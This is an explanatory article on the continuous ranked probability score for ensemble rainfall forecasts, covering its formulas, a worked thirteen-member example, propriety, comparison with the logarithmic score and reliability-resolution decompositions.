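# The Continuous Ranked Probability Score for Ensemble Rainfall Forecasts: Definition, Properties and Pitfalls with Small Ensembles

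## What is the CRPS and how is it calculated for an ensemble?

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far a forecast probability distribution lies from the observed value. Forecasters use it for quantities that vary along a scale, such as rainfall, temperature or river flow. If rainfall is in millimetres, so is the score. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores zero. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call it the most popular score of its kind in meteorology for real-valued quantities. Leutbecher and Haiden, in *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, write that it also guides the development of forecast systems at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and elsewhere.

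### Forecasts as distributions

The forecasts usually come from an ensemble. A weather centre runs its model several times with slightly altered inputs, or a machine-learning model draws several possible outcomes, and the result is a set of M values for the same time and place. Meteorologists call the set an ensemble and each value in it a member, a convention that Zamo and Naveau (2017), in *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information*, follow. Take thirteen members for one day's rainfall at one rain gauge: six of them 0 mm, and the others 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 mm. (Nothing hangs on the number thirteen; any modest ensemble would serve.)

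The mean of the thirteen rainfall members, 2 mm, hides the fact that nearly half of them are dry and two exceed 5 mm. Whether that matters depends on what the user stands to lose. *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables* (Laio and Tamea, 2007) illustrates this with an official who must choose a river level to protect against. Each extra unit of protection costs c, and each unit by which the river overtops the chosen level costs l. The cheapest choice on average is the level that the river will stay below with probability 1 − c/l. By the same rule, a rainfall user whose protection costs half the potential loss should prepare for 1 mm, and one whose protection costs a tenth of it should prepare for 6 mm, so serving both requires the distribution rather than a single forecast amount.

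The usual way to describe a distribution is with its cumulative distribution function, F, where F(z) is the probability of getting z or less. For an ensemble of M members, F(z) is the fraction of members at or below z, so its graph is a staircase that rises by 1/M at each member. Here F is 6/13 at 0 mm, because six members are dry, 8/13 at 1 mm, 9/13 at 2 mm, and so on up to 1 at 9 mm. The scoringrules page *Ensemble forecasts*, part of the documentation for a software library of forecast scores, points out that the staircase leaves no probability for an outcome beyond the largest member. In this example, more than 9 mm of rain therefore has zero probability. A forecaster who regards the members as a sample from a wider distribution would not accept that, and the fair CRPS is a variant for that case.

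The CRPS builds on two older, simpler scores. The mean absolute error (MAE) applies to forecasts that consist of one number. It is the average distance between forecast and observation, so errors of 2 mm and 1 mm on two days give an MAE of 1.5 mm. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, applies to forecasts of the probability of an event. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Four of the thirteen members exceed 2 mm, so the forecast probability of more than 2 mm is 4/13, or about 31%. If 4 mm falls, the Brier score is (4/13 − 1)², about 0.48. If the day is dry, it is (4/13)², about 0.09.

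Unlike the MAE, the Brier score evaluates forecast probabilities, but only at a chosen threshold, and a forecast that does well at 2 mm may do badly at 20 mm.

### The integral form

The CRPS removes the choice of threshold by using all of them. For a predictive distribution F and an observation y,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz .$$

The symbol 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 when the observed amount y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. As a function of z, it is a single step from 0 to 1 at the observation, which is the cumulative distribution function of a forecast that predicts the observed amount with certainty. The CRPS is the squared difference between the ensemble's cumulative distribution function and this step, integrated over all amounts z. At each z, the squared difference is the Brier score for the event "z or less", so the CRPS is the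 Brier score integrated over every possible threshold. Because rainfall cannot be negative, the integral can start at zero, as it does in *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026).

The CRPS of a rainfall forecast in millimetres is also in millimetres, because the formula multiplies a squared probability, which has no unit, by the width dz, which is in millimetres. In general, the score has the same unit as the observed variable, according to the documentation of climpred, a software package for checking climate predictions. Published scores can therefore be in different units, which matters when comparing them. For instance, *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) scores radar images of rain in dBZ, the logarithmic unit of radar reflectivity, and no simple factor converts an average in dBZ to one in millimetres.

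The CRPS came from decision analysis, not weather forecasting. In *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, Matheson and Winkler (1973) sought a payment that would induce people to reveal their whole distribution for an unknown quantity. Existing rules for continuous quantities used the probability density at the value that occurred and ignored how much probability lay nearby. Matheson and Winkler instead divided the scale at an arbitrary point and applied a quadratic yes-or-no rule to the stated probability of falling below it. Because the payment depended heavily on the choice of point, they integrated over all points. Their score was a payoff, so higher values were better; most later work reverses the sign. They also noticed that using a finite set of equally weighted points reproduces the ranked probability score, which Epstein had introduced in 1969 for forecasts in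 ordered categories, and they mention in a footnote that Brown had reached an apparently equivalent rule by another route.

Later authors generally cite the journal version, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (Matheson and Winkler, 1976), published in *Management Science*. Meteorologists more often know the score through *Decomposition of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score for Ensemble Prediction Systems* (Hersbach, 2000). Hersbach worked out the score for ensembles and applied it to the ECMWF ensemble. Hersbach describes the CRPS as a ranked probability score with infinitely many categories, each of zero width, which explains the name.

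### The kernel form

The same score has a second formula that needs no integral:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|x_i-y|\;-\;\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}|x_i-x_j| .$$

Here x₁ to x_M are the ensemble members. The single sum gives the mean distance from the members to the observation, in effect the MAE of the individual members. The double sum gives the mean distance between members over all ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. Half of this second mean, the spread term, is subtracted from the first to give the score. The spread term does not depend on the observation, so a forecaster can compute it in advance.

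Statisticians call this the kernel form or the energy form. For a general distribution F, it is E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are two independent draws from F and E is the average over such draws. F must have a finite mean, which an ensemble always has. Zamo and Naveau prove that the integral and kernel forms are identical for an ensemble. Using M² as the divisor in the spread term gives the standard CRPS, which treats the M members as the complete forecast.

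Scattering the members more widely cannot improve the score without limit, even though the subtracted term grows with the spread. The integral form adds up squares, so the score is never negative, and the mean distance to the observation is always at least as large as the spread term.

### Thirteen members and 4 mm of rain

Suppose the gauge records 4 mm. For the kernel form, the six dry members each lie 4 mm from the observation, which makes 24 mm. The two members at 1 mm add 6, and those at 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 mm add 2, 1, 0, 2 and 5. The total is 40 mm and the mean distance is 40/13 = 3.077 mm. The distances between members, over all 169 ordered pairs, sum to 456 mm, and the spread term is 456/(2 × 169) = 456/338 = 1.349 mm. Hence

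$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac{40}{13}-\frac{456}{338}=\frac{292}{169}\approx 1.728\ \text{mm}.$$

For the integral form, note that both curves are flat between successive amounts, so the integral is a sum of rectangles.

| Rainfall (mm) | Forecast F | Observed step | Squared gap | Width (mm) | Contribution (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 6/13 | 0 | 36/169 | 1 | 36/169 |
| 1 to 2 | 8/13 | 0 | 64/169 | 1 | 64/169 |
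| 2 to 3 | 9/13 | 0 | 81/169 | 1 | 81/169 |
| 3 to 4 | 10/13 | 0 | 100/169 | 1 | 100/169 |
| 4 to 6 | 11/13 | 1 | 4/169 | 2 | 8/169 |
| 6 to 9 | 12/13 | 1 | 1/169 | 3 | 3/169 |

The contributions again add up to 292/169. An advantage of the table over the kernel form is that it shows where the error arises. Of the 292 parts, 281 come from amounts below 4 mm, where the ensemble put too much probability on little or no rain. The members at 6 and 9 mm add almost nothing to the score.

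The two calculations agree because squaring the gap subtracts F(1 − F) from it at every rainfall amount z. Below the observation the gap is F, and F² = F − F(1 − F). Above it the gap is 1 − F, and (1 − F)² = (1 − F) − F(1 − F). The integral of the unsquared gap over z is the mean distance between the members and the observation. For example, a dry member contributes 1/13 to the gap from 0 to 4 mm. The integral of F(1 − F) is the spread term. Where k of the M members lie at or below z, F(1 − F) equals k(M − k)/M², and k(M − k) is the number of pairs with one member on each side of z. Each pair straddles z over a range equal to the distance between its two members, so integrating k(M − k) over z gives the sum of the distances between all pairs.

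The square in the formula therefore matters. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (2025), an ECMWF technical memorandum by Karan Ruparell and colleagues, describes the score in words as the area between the two curves, although its formula includes the square. In the example, the unsquared area is 40/13, or 3.077 mm, which is the mean distance to the observation with no allowance for spread. Using the shaded area on a diagram as the CRPS therefore overestimates the score.

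Approximating the integral numerically can also distort the score. *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* replaces the integral with a sum over ten bins, whose edges are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 mm, then double up to 128 mm. On those bins, the thirteen members score 1.69 mm if the curves are evaluated at the lower edge of each bin and 0.85 mm if they are evaluated at the upper edge. This is a harsh example because the observation lies exactly on an edge, and averaging over many cases should reduce the effect. Approximation is hard to avoid when a model outputs only binned probabilities, but there is no reason to approximate when the members are available, because the kernel form is exact.

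A tutorial for the Python package `scores` has a second worked example that readers can use to test their own code. The ten ensemble members are temperatures of 5.0, 3.8, 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0, 2.9, 2.7, 2.0 and 1.2 degrees, and the observed temperature is 4.5 degrees. The mean distance between the members and the observation is 1.61 and the spread term is 0.499, so the standard CRPS is 1.61 − 0.499 = 1.111.

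### One member, and the quantile form

With a single member x, the spread term is zero and the kernel form reduces to |x − y|. The integral form gives the same result, because the forecast and the observation are both single steps that differ by 1 between x and y and are equal elsewhere, so the area is |x − y|. A single forecast of 2 mm on the day with 4 mm of rain therefore scores 2 mm, and the mean CRPS of a series of single forecasts is their mean absolute error (MAE). Many studies use this property to compare single forecasts and ensembles on one scale, though the comparison may not be fair.

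There is a third way of writing the score, through quantiles. The quantile F⁻¹(α) is the smallest amount at which F reaches the probability α, and

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_0^1 2\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{y\le F^{-1}(\alpha)\}-\alpha\bigr)\bigl(F^{-1}(\alpha)-y\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

This form is convenient when a forecast is given as quantiles rather than ensemble members, and *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) uses it for that purpose. It also connects the score to the official on the riverbank. If α = 1 − c/l, the quantity under the integral is, up to a rescaling, the expense that Laio and Tamea calculate for a user with cost-loss ratio c/l. The CRPS is then an equally weighted average over users with every such ratio.

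The factor 2 is easy to omit. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, leave it out of the quantile integral. The general quantile integral in the scoringrules documentation also lacks it, but the separate formula for ensembles there includes it and gives 292/169 for the thirteen members. A single-member ensemble is a quick test because the integral without the 2 equals half the absolute error.

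### Mean score and skill score

One day's CRPS depends largely on chance. With the same thirteen members, the score would have been 0.651 mm on a dry day and 5.651 mm on a day with 9 mm of rain. Forecasters therefore average the CRPS over many forecasts and their observations, and when two systems have forecast the same cases, they prefer the one with the lower mean. For maps, they average over places as well as times. Leutbecher (2016), in *Ensemble Verification II*, notes that the mean for two samples combined is the average of their separate means, weighted by sample size. For example, ninety days with a mean CRPS of 1 mm and thirty days with a mean of 2 mm give an overall mean of 1.25 mm.

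Mean scores from different sets of cases are another matter. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen point out that weather is easier to predict in some places and periods than in others, so that a lower mean may reflect easier weather and not a better forecast. The common remedy is a skill score, which compares the forecast with a reference on the same cases:

$$\mathrm{CRPSS}=1-\frac{\text{mean CRPS of the forecast}}{\text{mean CRPS of the reference}} .$$

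A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, a forecast as good as the reference has a score of 0, and a worse one has a negative score. The reference is often climatology, the record of rainfall on comparable past days. Suppose that record holds ten days, seven of them dry and three with 2, 5 and 10 mm. Suppose also that the thirteen members above were the forecast for each of three days, on which 4, 0 and 1 mm fell.

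| Observed (mm) | CRPS, thirteen members (mm) | CRPS, climatology (mm) | One minus the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.728 | 2.350 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.651 | 0.350 | −0.86 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.750 | 0.23 |
| Mean of the three days | 0.984 | 1.150 | 0.14 |

The skill score, calculated from the two means, is 0.14, a modest gain over climatology. Averaging the three daily values in the last column would instead give −0.12, a loss, because the reference score on the dry day is so small that a difference of 0.3 mm dominates the average. The definition therefore requires averaging the scores before dividing.

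## Why does the CRPS reward honest forecasts?

Ranking forecasters by mean score makes sense only if none of them can improve their score by stating probabilities they do not believe. Some plausible scores do not meet this condition. Leutbecher gives the example of a linear score, the absolute difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if it does not). Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 40%. Stating 40% gives an expected score of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, while stating 0% gives 0.40. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by stating 0%. Meteorologists call this hedging. The Brier score, which squares the difference, removes this incentive because the expected score is 0.24 for the honest 40% and 0.40 for 0%.

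### Proper and strictly proper scores

Let S(F, y) be the score of a forecast F when y occurs, and let S(F, G) be its expected value when outcomes follow the distribution G. The score is proper if S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G. The stricter condition is needed because a score that gave every forecast zero would be proper but useless. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the term "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952. According to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008), the central argument for such scores is that a forecaster's probabilities should not depend on the reward system.

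An improper score can lead developers to choose the wrong computer model, even though a model has no beliefs to misstate. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) demonstrates this with five artificial forecasters. Three make the best possible use of their information, which is poor for one, moderate for another and good for the third. The other two have the same good information as the third but issue the wrong distribution. The CRPS and the logarithmic score, which are both strictly proper, rank the five forecasters correctly, but an improper score ranks one of the two faulty forecasters first.

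### The expected CRPS

The proof that the CRPS is proper takes only a few lines. Fix an amount z and let the outcome Y follow G. The indicator 1{Y ≤ z} equals 1 with probability G(z) and 0 otherwise, so its mean is G(z), and so is the mean of its square. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{Y\le z\}\bigr)^2=F^2-2FG+G=(F-G)^2+G(1-G),$$

and integrating over all z gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CRPS}(F,Y)=\int (F-G)^2\,dz+\int G(1-G)\,dz .$$

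The second integral, which statisticians call the entropy of G, does not contain F, so it depends only on the weather. It is the expected score of a forecaster who states G exactly. The first integral, the divergence between F and G, is the amount added to the expected score when the forecaster states F instead. It is never negative, and it is zero only when F and G are the same distribution. Gneiting and Raftery require the distributions to have finite means for the score to be strictly proper.

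Suppose a forecaster believes that tomorrow's rainfall follows the thirteen-member distribution of the earlier example. Forecasting the full distribution gives an expected CRPS of 1.349 mm, which is the spread term already calculated. Forecasting only its median, 1 mm, adds a divergence of 97/169 = 0.574 mm and raises the expected score to 1.923 mm. Without the spread term, the score would be the mean distance to the observation. Its expected value would be 2.698 mm for the full distribution and 1.923 mm for the median, so the forecaster would do best by giving only the median and leaving out all uncertainty.

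### Does subtracting the spread favour wide ensembles?

The CRPS is proper, as the ECMWF memorandum by Ruparell and colleagues points out, so a forecaster cannot expect to gain from adding too much spread. The score's lower bound of zero would limit such a gain but not rule it out. In the kernel form, wider scatter moves members away from the observation, which raises the score, and the form subtracts only half of the mean distance between members.

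A normal distribution shows where the balance lies. For a forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Gneiting and Raftery give the closed formula

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[u\bigl(2\Phi(u)-1\bigr)+2\varphi(u)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],\qquad u=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution. If outcomes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the forecast has the correct mean, averaging over the outcomes gives

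$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac{\sqrt{2(1+\sigma^2)}-\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} .$$

| Forecast standard deviation | CRPS if y = 0 | CRPS if y = 1 | CRPS if y = 3 | Expected CRPS | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.726 | 2.718 | 0.610 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.234 | 0.602 | 2.437 | 0.564 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.467 | 0.663 | 1.989 | 0.656 | 0.092 |

The correct spread has the lowest expected score. A standard deviation of 10 would give an expected score of 2.38, more than four times the minimum, so greatly overstating the spread makes the score worse on average.

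A forecast that doubles every rainfall amount in the true distribution has exactly twice the divergence of one that halves every amount. More generally, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that, for any distribution with a finite mean, multiplying all amounts by σ gives σ times the divergence of dividing them by σ. This follows because the integral of (F − G)² stays the same when F and G are exchanged and is multiplied by σ when the rainfall axis is stretched by σ. If the thirteen-member distribution is the truth, halving every amount gives a divergence of 22/169 = 0.130 mm, and doubling every amount gives 44/169 = 0.260 mm.

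Among imperfect forecasts, then, the CRPS penalizes those that are too narrow less than those that are too wide. Buchweitz and colleagues checked this on summer temperature extremes from 30 climate models. Where a model's distribution was too wide, they made it too narrow by the same factor, and the average divergence fell for all 30 models.

### Comparison with the logarithmic score

The main alternative for continuous quantities is the logarithmic score, −log f(y), where f(y) is the forecast's probability density at the observed value. It is also strictly proper for forecasts that have a density. In the normal example, its expected values, using natural logarithms, are 2.23, 1.42 and 1.74 for standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2. The correct forecast again ranks first, but the wide forecast now ranks second and the narrow one last. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, reports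 the same disagreement between the two scores for such pairs of normal forecasts, and adds that another strictly proper score, the spherical score, gives both forecasts in a pair the same expected value.

The disagreement affects real rankings. Buchweitz and colleagues compared ten leading teams that forecast Covid-19 deaths in the United States. The four with the widest forecasts ranked on average two places higher under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS. The four with the narrowest forecasts ranked on average 1.75 places higher under the CRPS.

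The CRPS is practical for ensembles because it does not require a density. The cumulative distribution function of a thirteen-member ensemble is a step function, which has no density, so computing a logarithmic score requires smoothing the members into a curve first, and the result depends on the smoothing. Gneiting and Raftery mention another obstacle for rainfall, which has a positive probability of being exactly zero. Statisticians can define a density that allows for this, but Gneiting and Raftery find it more compelling to score the cumulative distribution function directly.

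The CRPS is also finite for every ensemble, whatever amount of rain falls. Above the largest member, it rises by 1 mm for each extra millimetre of rain, so the thirteen members score 26.651 mm if 30 mm falls. The logarithmic score is infinite for any forecast that gives the outcome zero density, and for a normal forecast it grows with the square of the distance between the mean and the outcome. According to Buchweitz and colleagues, supporters of the infinite penalty think it makes forecasters consider every possible event carefully, while opponents object that it makes them assign tiny, arbitrary probabilities to avoid it. The objection is reasonable for thirteen members, because they contain almost no information about such probabilities.

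Because of this tolerance, the CRPS penalizes forecasts only mildly for missing rare events. Suppose the true chances are 99% for a dry day and 1% for 50 mm. The cumulative distribution of a forecast of certain dryness differs from the true one by 0.01 between 0 and 50 mm, so its divergence is 0.01² × 50 = 0.005 mm. Even a perfect forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.495 mm, so ignoring the chance of rain worsens the expected score by only about 1%, whereas the expected logarithmic score of the same forecast is infinite.

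The milder penalty helps somewhat when data contain outliers. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) finds that, for normal forecasts, the CRPS is less sensitive to outliers than the logarithmic score, which a few extreme observations can cause to favour models with too much variance. This advantage does not hold for every distribution, and the CRPS does not meet the paper's formal definition of robustness.

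Du objects that, for a given forecast, the CRPS is best when the outcome falls at the forecast median, even if the forecast gave values there no probability. Take an ensemble with half its members dry and half at 20 mm. Its CRPS is 5 mm for any observation from 0 to 20 mm, so an observation of 10 mm, which no member predicted, scores as well as one of 0 or 20 mm. Du recommends always reporting the logarithmic score, which depends only on the density at the outcome and can be interpreted in bits of information. Du also shows that a smooth change of variable preserves the logarithmic score's rankings but may not preserve those of the CRPS, so scoring the logarithm of rainfall amounts could change how the CRPS ranks imperfect forecasts.

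Gneiting and Raftery see sensitivity to distance as a merit, because a score without it gives no credit for probability placed close to the outcome. Their view seems stronger for rainfall amounts, since a forecast of 9 mm is nearly right when 10 mm falls. Du's example does not contradict propriety, because a forecaster who really expects either 0 or 20 mm still gets the best expected CRPS by forecasting that.

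### Limits of propriety

Propriety concerns expected scores, so a wrong forecast can still score better than the correct one in a single case. In the normal example, the forecast with standard deviation 0.5 scores better than the correct one whenever the outcome lies within about 0.6 of the mean, which happens in 45% of cases. The forecast with standard deviation 2 scores better than the correct one in about 23% of cases. Distinguishing the forecasts reliably requires averaging over many cases, and propriety does not determine how many. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) compares proper scores by the number of past forecasts each needs to identify, with a given probability, a perfect forecaster.

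The guarantee is weaker for real forecasts, which are never perfect. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) points out that strict propriety identifies the best forecast but generally guarantees nothing about forecasts close to it. Nobody can tell whether a mean score has reached its minimum, because the true distribution is unknown. Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper scores will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the score has to suit the application.

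A forecast with a worse CRPS can be better for a particular user, as the forecasts with halved and doubled rainfall show. The halved forecast does better on the CRPS, 0.130 mm against 0.260 mm. Suppose a user pays 0.02 for each millimetre of protection and loses 1 for each millimetre of rain above the protected level. By the cost-loss rule of Laio and Tamea, this user should prepare for the largest of the thirteen members, which is 4.5 mm in the halved forecast and 18 mm in the doubled one. If the original thirteen-member distribution is the truth, the user's average expense is 0.55 with the halved forecast and 0.36 with the doubled one. A forecast of the true distribution would give the lowest average expense, 0.18.

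Buchweitz and colleagues show that forecasters can also improve their expected score by adjusting their estimate of the uncertainty when the spread of future outcomes may differ from the spread in past data. Suppose the past standard deviation was 1, but the future one is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. A forecaster who has to issue a normal distribution centred on the correct mean then gets the best expected CRPS with a standard deviation of about 1.15. The CRPS is still proper, because the forecaster's full belief is a mixture of two normal distributions, and issuing that mixture would give a better expected score.

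Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. They cite Murphy's finding that, for the Brier skill score, the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, and they suggest that similar arguments may apply to other skill scores. A CRPSS computed from only a few days is therefore a poor basis for rewarding forecasters.

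Propriety applies to the distribution that the forecaster issues. If the staircase of thirteen members is the whole forecast, F is that staircase and the identity holds. If the members are a random sample from a wider predictive distribution, the standard CRPS scores the sample rather than that distribution. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods…*, notes that the result is then biased and rewards overconfident forecasts. A weather centre that tuned its model to minimise the standard CRPS of a small ensemble could therefore end up with members too close together, even though the CRPS is strictly proper.

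## How does the score split into reliability and sharpness?

The mean CRPS does not split into reliability and sharpness. The usual decomposition has three terms, and sharpness is not one of them:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CRPS}}=\mathrm{MCB}-\mathrm{DSC}+\mathrm{UNC}.$$

MCB (miscalibration) measures how far forecast probabilities differ from observed frequencies. DSC (discrimination, or resolution) measures how well the forecasts separate occasions with different outcomes. UNC is the uncertainty of the weather itself, which the forecaster cannot influence. Hersbach and many others call the miscalibration term "reliability", so a large reliability value means an unreliable forecast.

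Sharpness is a property of the forecast only, as Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*. A forecast of exactly 5 mm every day is perfectly sharp but has no discrimination, because it is the same on wet and dry days. Sharper forecasts necessarily discriminate better only when calibration is perfect, because the expected CRPS then equals the mean spread term of the kernel form, and DSC is UNC minus that term. If MCB is not zero, moving the members closer together may only make the forecast less accurate.

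The spread term does not measure reliability either, because it is the same whatever amount of rain falls and so cannot measure agreement with observations. The documentation page for *earthkit.meteo.score.crps_from_ensemble*, a function in ECMWF's earthkit-meteo library, splits the kernel form into a penalty for members above the observation, a penalty for members below it, and the spread, which is subtracted. For the thirteen members and 4 mm of rain, these are 0.538, 2.538 and 1.349 mm, which give the CRPS of 1.728 mm.

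### The general recipe

Murphy derived the first such decomposition in 1973, for the Brier score. Arnold and colleagues credit Siegert (2017) with a simpler account of it, which also works for other scores. It requires three mean scores: that of the original forecasts, that of a recalibrated version, and that of a climatological forecast, which gives the overall observed frequency every time. Recalibrating means replacing each forecast probability with the frequency at which the event actually followed it. Then

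- MCB is the original score minus the recalibrated score;
- DSC is the climatological score minus the recalibrated score;
- UNC is the climatological score.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on ten days, one of which is wet, and an 80% chance on ten others, seven of which are wet. The mean Brier score is 0.175. Replacing the two forecasts with the observed frequencies, 10% and 70%, lowers the score to 0.150. A constant forecast of 40%, the overall frequency, scores 0.240. Miscalibration is then 0.175 − 0.150 = 0.025, discrimination is 0.240 − 0.150 = 0.090, and uncertainty is 0.240. The mean score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, or 0.025 − 0.090 + 0.240 = 0.175.

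The terms depend on which score is decomposed as well as on the forecasts. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) decomposes scores for one set of solar flare forecasts and obtains an uncertainty term of 0.211 with the Brier score and 0.614 with the logarithmic score.

For the CRPS, the climatological forecast is the distribution of all observations in the sample. Its mean score is half the average distance between two observations, over all ordered pairs. With this forecast as the reference, the skill score is (DSC − MCB)/UNC.

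Leutbecher warns that a climatology pooled from different places or seasons produces fictitious skill. Suppose one gauge always records 0 mm and another always records 10 mm, with equally many observations from each. The pooled uncertainty is 2.5 mm. A forecaster who knows only which gauge is which has a discrimination of 2.5 mm, the maximum possible, without predicting any change in the weather.

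Bröcker shows that strictly proper scores can be split this way when the outcome can take only finitely many values. The practical difficulty with the CRPS is recalibration. Forecasters often issue the same probability of rain many times, but a whole ensemble rarely repeats exactly, so there are few earlier occasions with the same forecast from which to take the observed frequencies. The published methods differ mainly in how they deal with this.

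### Hersbach's method

Hersbach compares ranks instead of whole distributions. The steps are as follows.

1. On each occasion, sort the M members from lowest to highest. In the gap between members ℓ and ℓ + 1, the forecast's cumulative distribution function is p = ℓ/M.
2. Measure how much of the gap lies below the observation (α) and how much lies above it (β). The gap contributes αp² + β(1 − p)² to the CRPS.
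3. Average α and β over all occasions, separately for each gap. Their sum, g, is the average width of the gap. The ratio of the average β to g, written o, is roughly the frequency with which the observation falls below the gap.

Substituting these averages into the score gives

$$\overline{\mathrm{CRPS}}=\sum_{\ell} g_\ell\,(p_\ell-o_\ell)^2+\sum_{\ell} g_\ell\,o_\ell(1-o_\ell).$$

The first sum is the reliability term. Hersbach relates the second sum to the ensemble's average spread and the behaviour of its outliers. The resolution is the uncertainty minus the second sum. Observations below the lowest member or above the highest add similar terms for the two outer regions.

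The earlier skill score example used the same thirteen members as the forecast on three days, which had 4, 0 and 1 mm of rain.

| Gap (mm) | Forecast p | Observed o | Width g (mm) | g(p − o)² | g·o(1 − o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 6/13 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.0164 | 2/9 |
| 1 to 2 | 8/13 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.0026 | 2/9 |
| 2 to 3 | 9/13 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.0007 | 2/9 |
| 3 to 4 | 10/13 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.0105 | 2/9 |
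| 4 to 6 | 11/13 | 1 | 2 | 0.0473 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | 12/13 | 1 | 3 | 0.0178 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.0953 | 8/9 |

The two totals add up to 0.984 mm, the mean CRPS found earlier. The uncertainty of the three observations is also 8/9, so the resolution is zero, as it should be for a forecast that never changes. In real data the members differ from day to day, but the method treats the gap between the ninth and tenth members as the same gap even if it runs from 2 to 3 mm on one day and from 11 to 15 mm on another.

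Leutbecher notes that the components, unlike the CRPS itself, are not additive. The reliability term for a year therefore has to be calculated from the α and β averages for the whole year, not by averaging the twelve monthly terms.

### The link to the rank histogram

The rank histogram, an older check on ensembles, shows how often the observation falls in each position among the sorted members. An ensemble of M members has M + 1 positions, so thirteen members give fourteen. In a reliable ensemble all positions are equally likely, so the histogram of many cases is roughly flat. Usually, a U shape means the members are too close together, a dome means they are too far apart, and a slope means they are biased.

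If a gap had the same width every time, its o would be close to the fraction of observations ranked below it, which is the sum of the histogram bars below the gap. But widths vary, and Hersbach's averages give more weight to occasions when the gap is wide. For rainfall, those tend to be wet and uncertain days. So a flat histogram is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliability term of zero, as Arnold and colleagues show with constructed examples.

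Both checks can also miss errors that cancel. Arnold and colleagues analyse an example by Candille and Talagrand, rescaled here to rainfall. On half of all occasions, the forecast spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 10 mm, but the actual amounts fall more often near 0 than near 10. On the other half, the forecast covers 10 to 20 mm evenly, but the actual amounts fall more often near 20 than near 10. Observations rank too low in the first group and too high in the second, so the overall histogram is flat and Hersbach's term is zero. Yet a user who adjusted each kind of forecast separately would reduce the mean CRPS from 1.67 to 1.33 mm.

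The resolution term also has faults, because Hersbach defines it as what remains after accounting for reliability and uncertainty. In another rescaled example from Arnold and colleagues, an ensemble has members at 10 and 16 mm on two days with 12 and 14 mm of rain. The CRPS is 1.5 mm, the uncertainty is 0.5 mm and the reliability term is zero, which leaves a resolution of −1 mm. The resolution should be zero because the forecast is the same on both days, and no forecast should have a negative resolution.

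Arnold and colleagues propose a modified version that drops the outer regions and counts the whole gap whenever the observation is below the gap's upper end. This makes the method easier to extend to continuous distributions but does not fix these faults. In the same example, the modified version gives a reliability term of 1.5 mm and a resolution of 0.5 mm.

### Ties on dry days

Hersbach's formulas assume that the observation never equals a member, and every dry day with at least one dry member breaks this assumption. According to Arnold and colleagues, the original method then assigns zero length to the gaps on both sides of the tied value. For the thirteen members on a dry day, the gap from 0 to 1 mm would vanish from the calculation and the CRPS would come out as 0.361 mm instead of 0.651 mm. (The gaps between the six dry members have no width and cause no trouble.)

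The remedy is to imagine a tiny amount of rain shrinking to nothing. The gap from 0 to 1 mm then lies entirely above the observation, so β is 1 mm and α is zero. The table above and the modified method both follow this rule, but software may not. Arnold and colleagues criticize how `crpsDecomposition`, a function in the R package `verification`, handles ties. The formulas in the earthkit-meteo documentation use only strict inequalities, which leaves ties undefined. Users can test any implementation by checking that its components add up to the CRPS from the kernel form.

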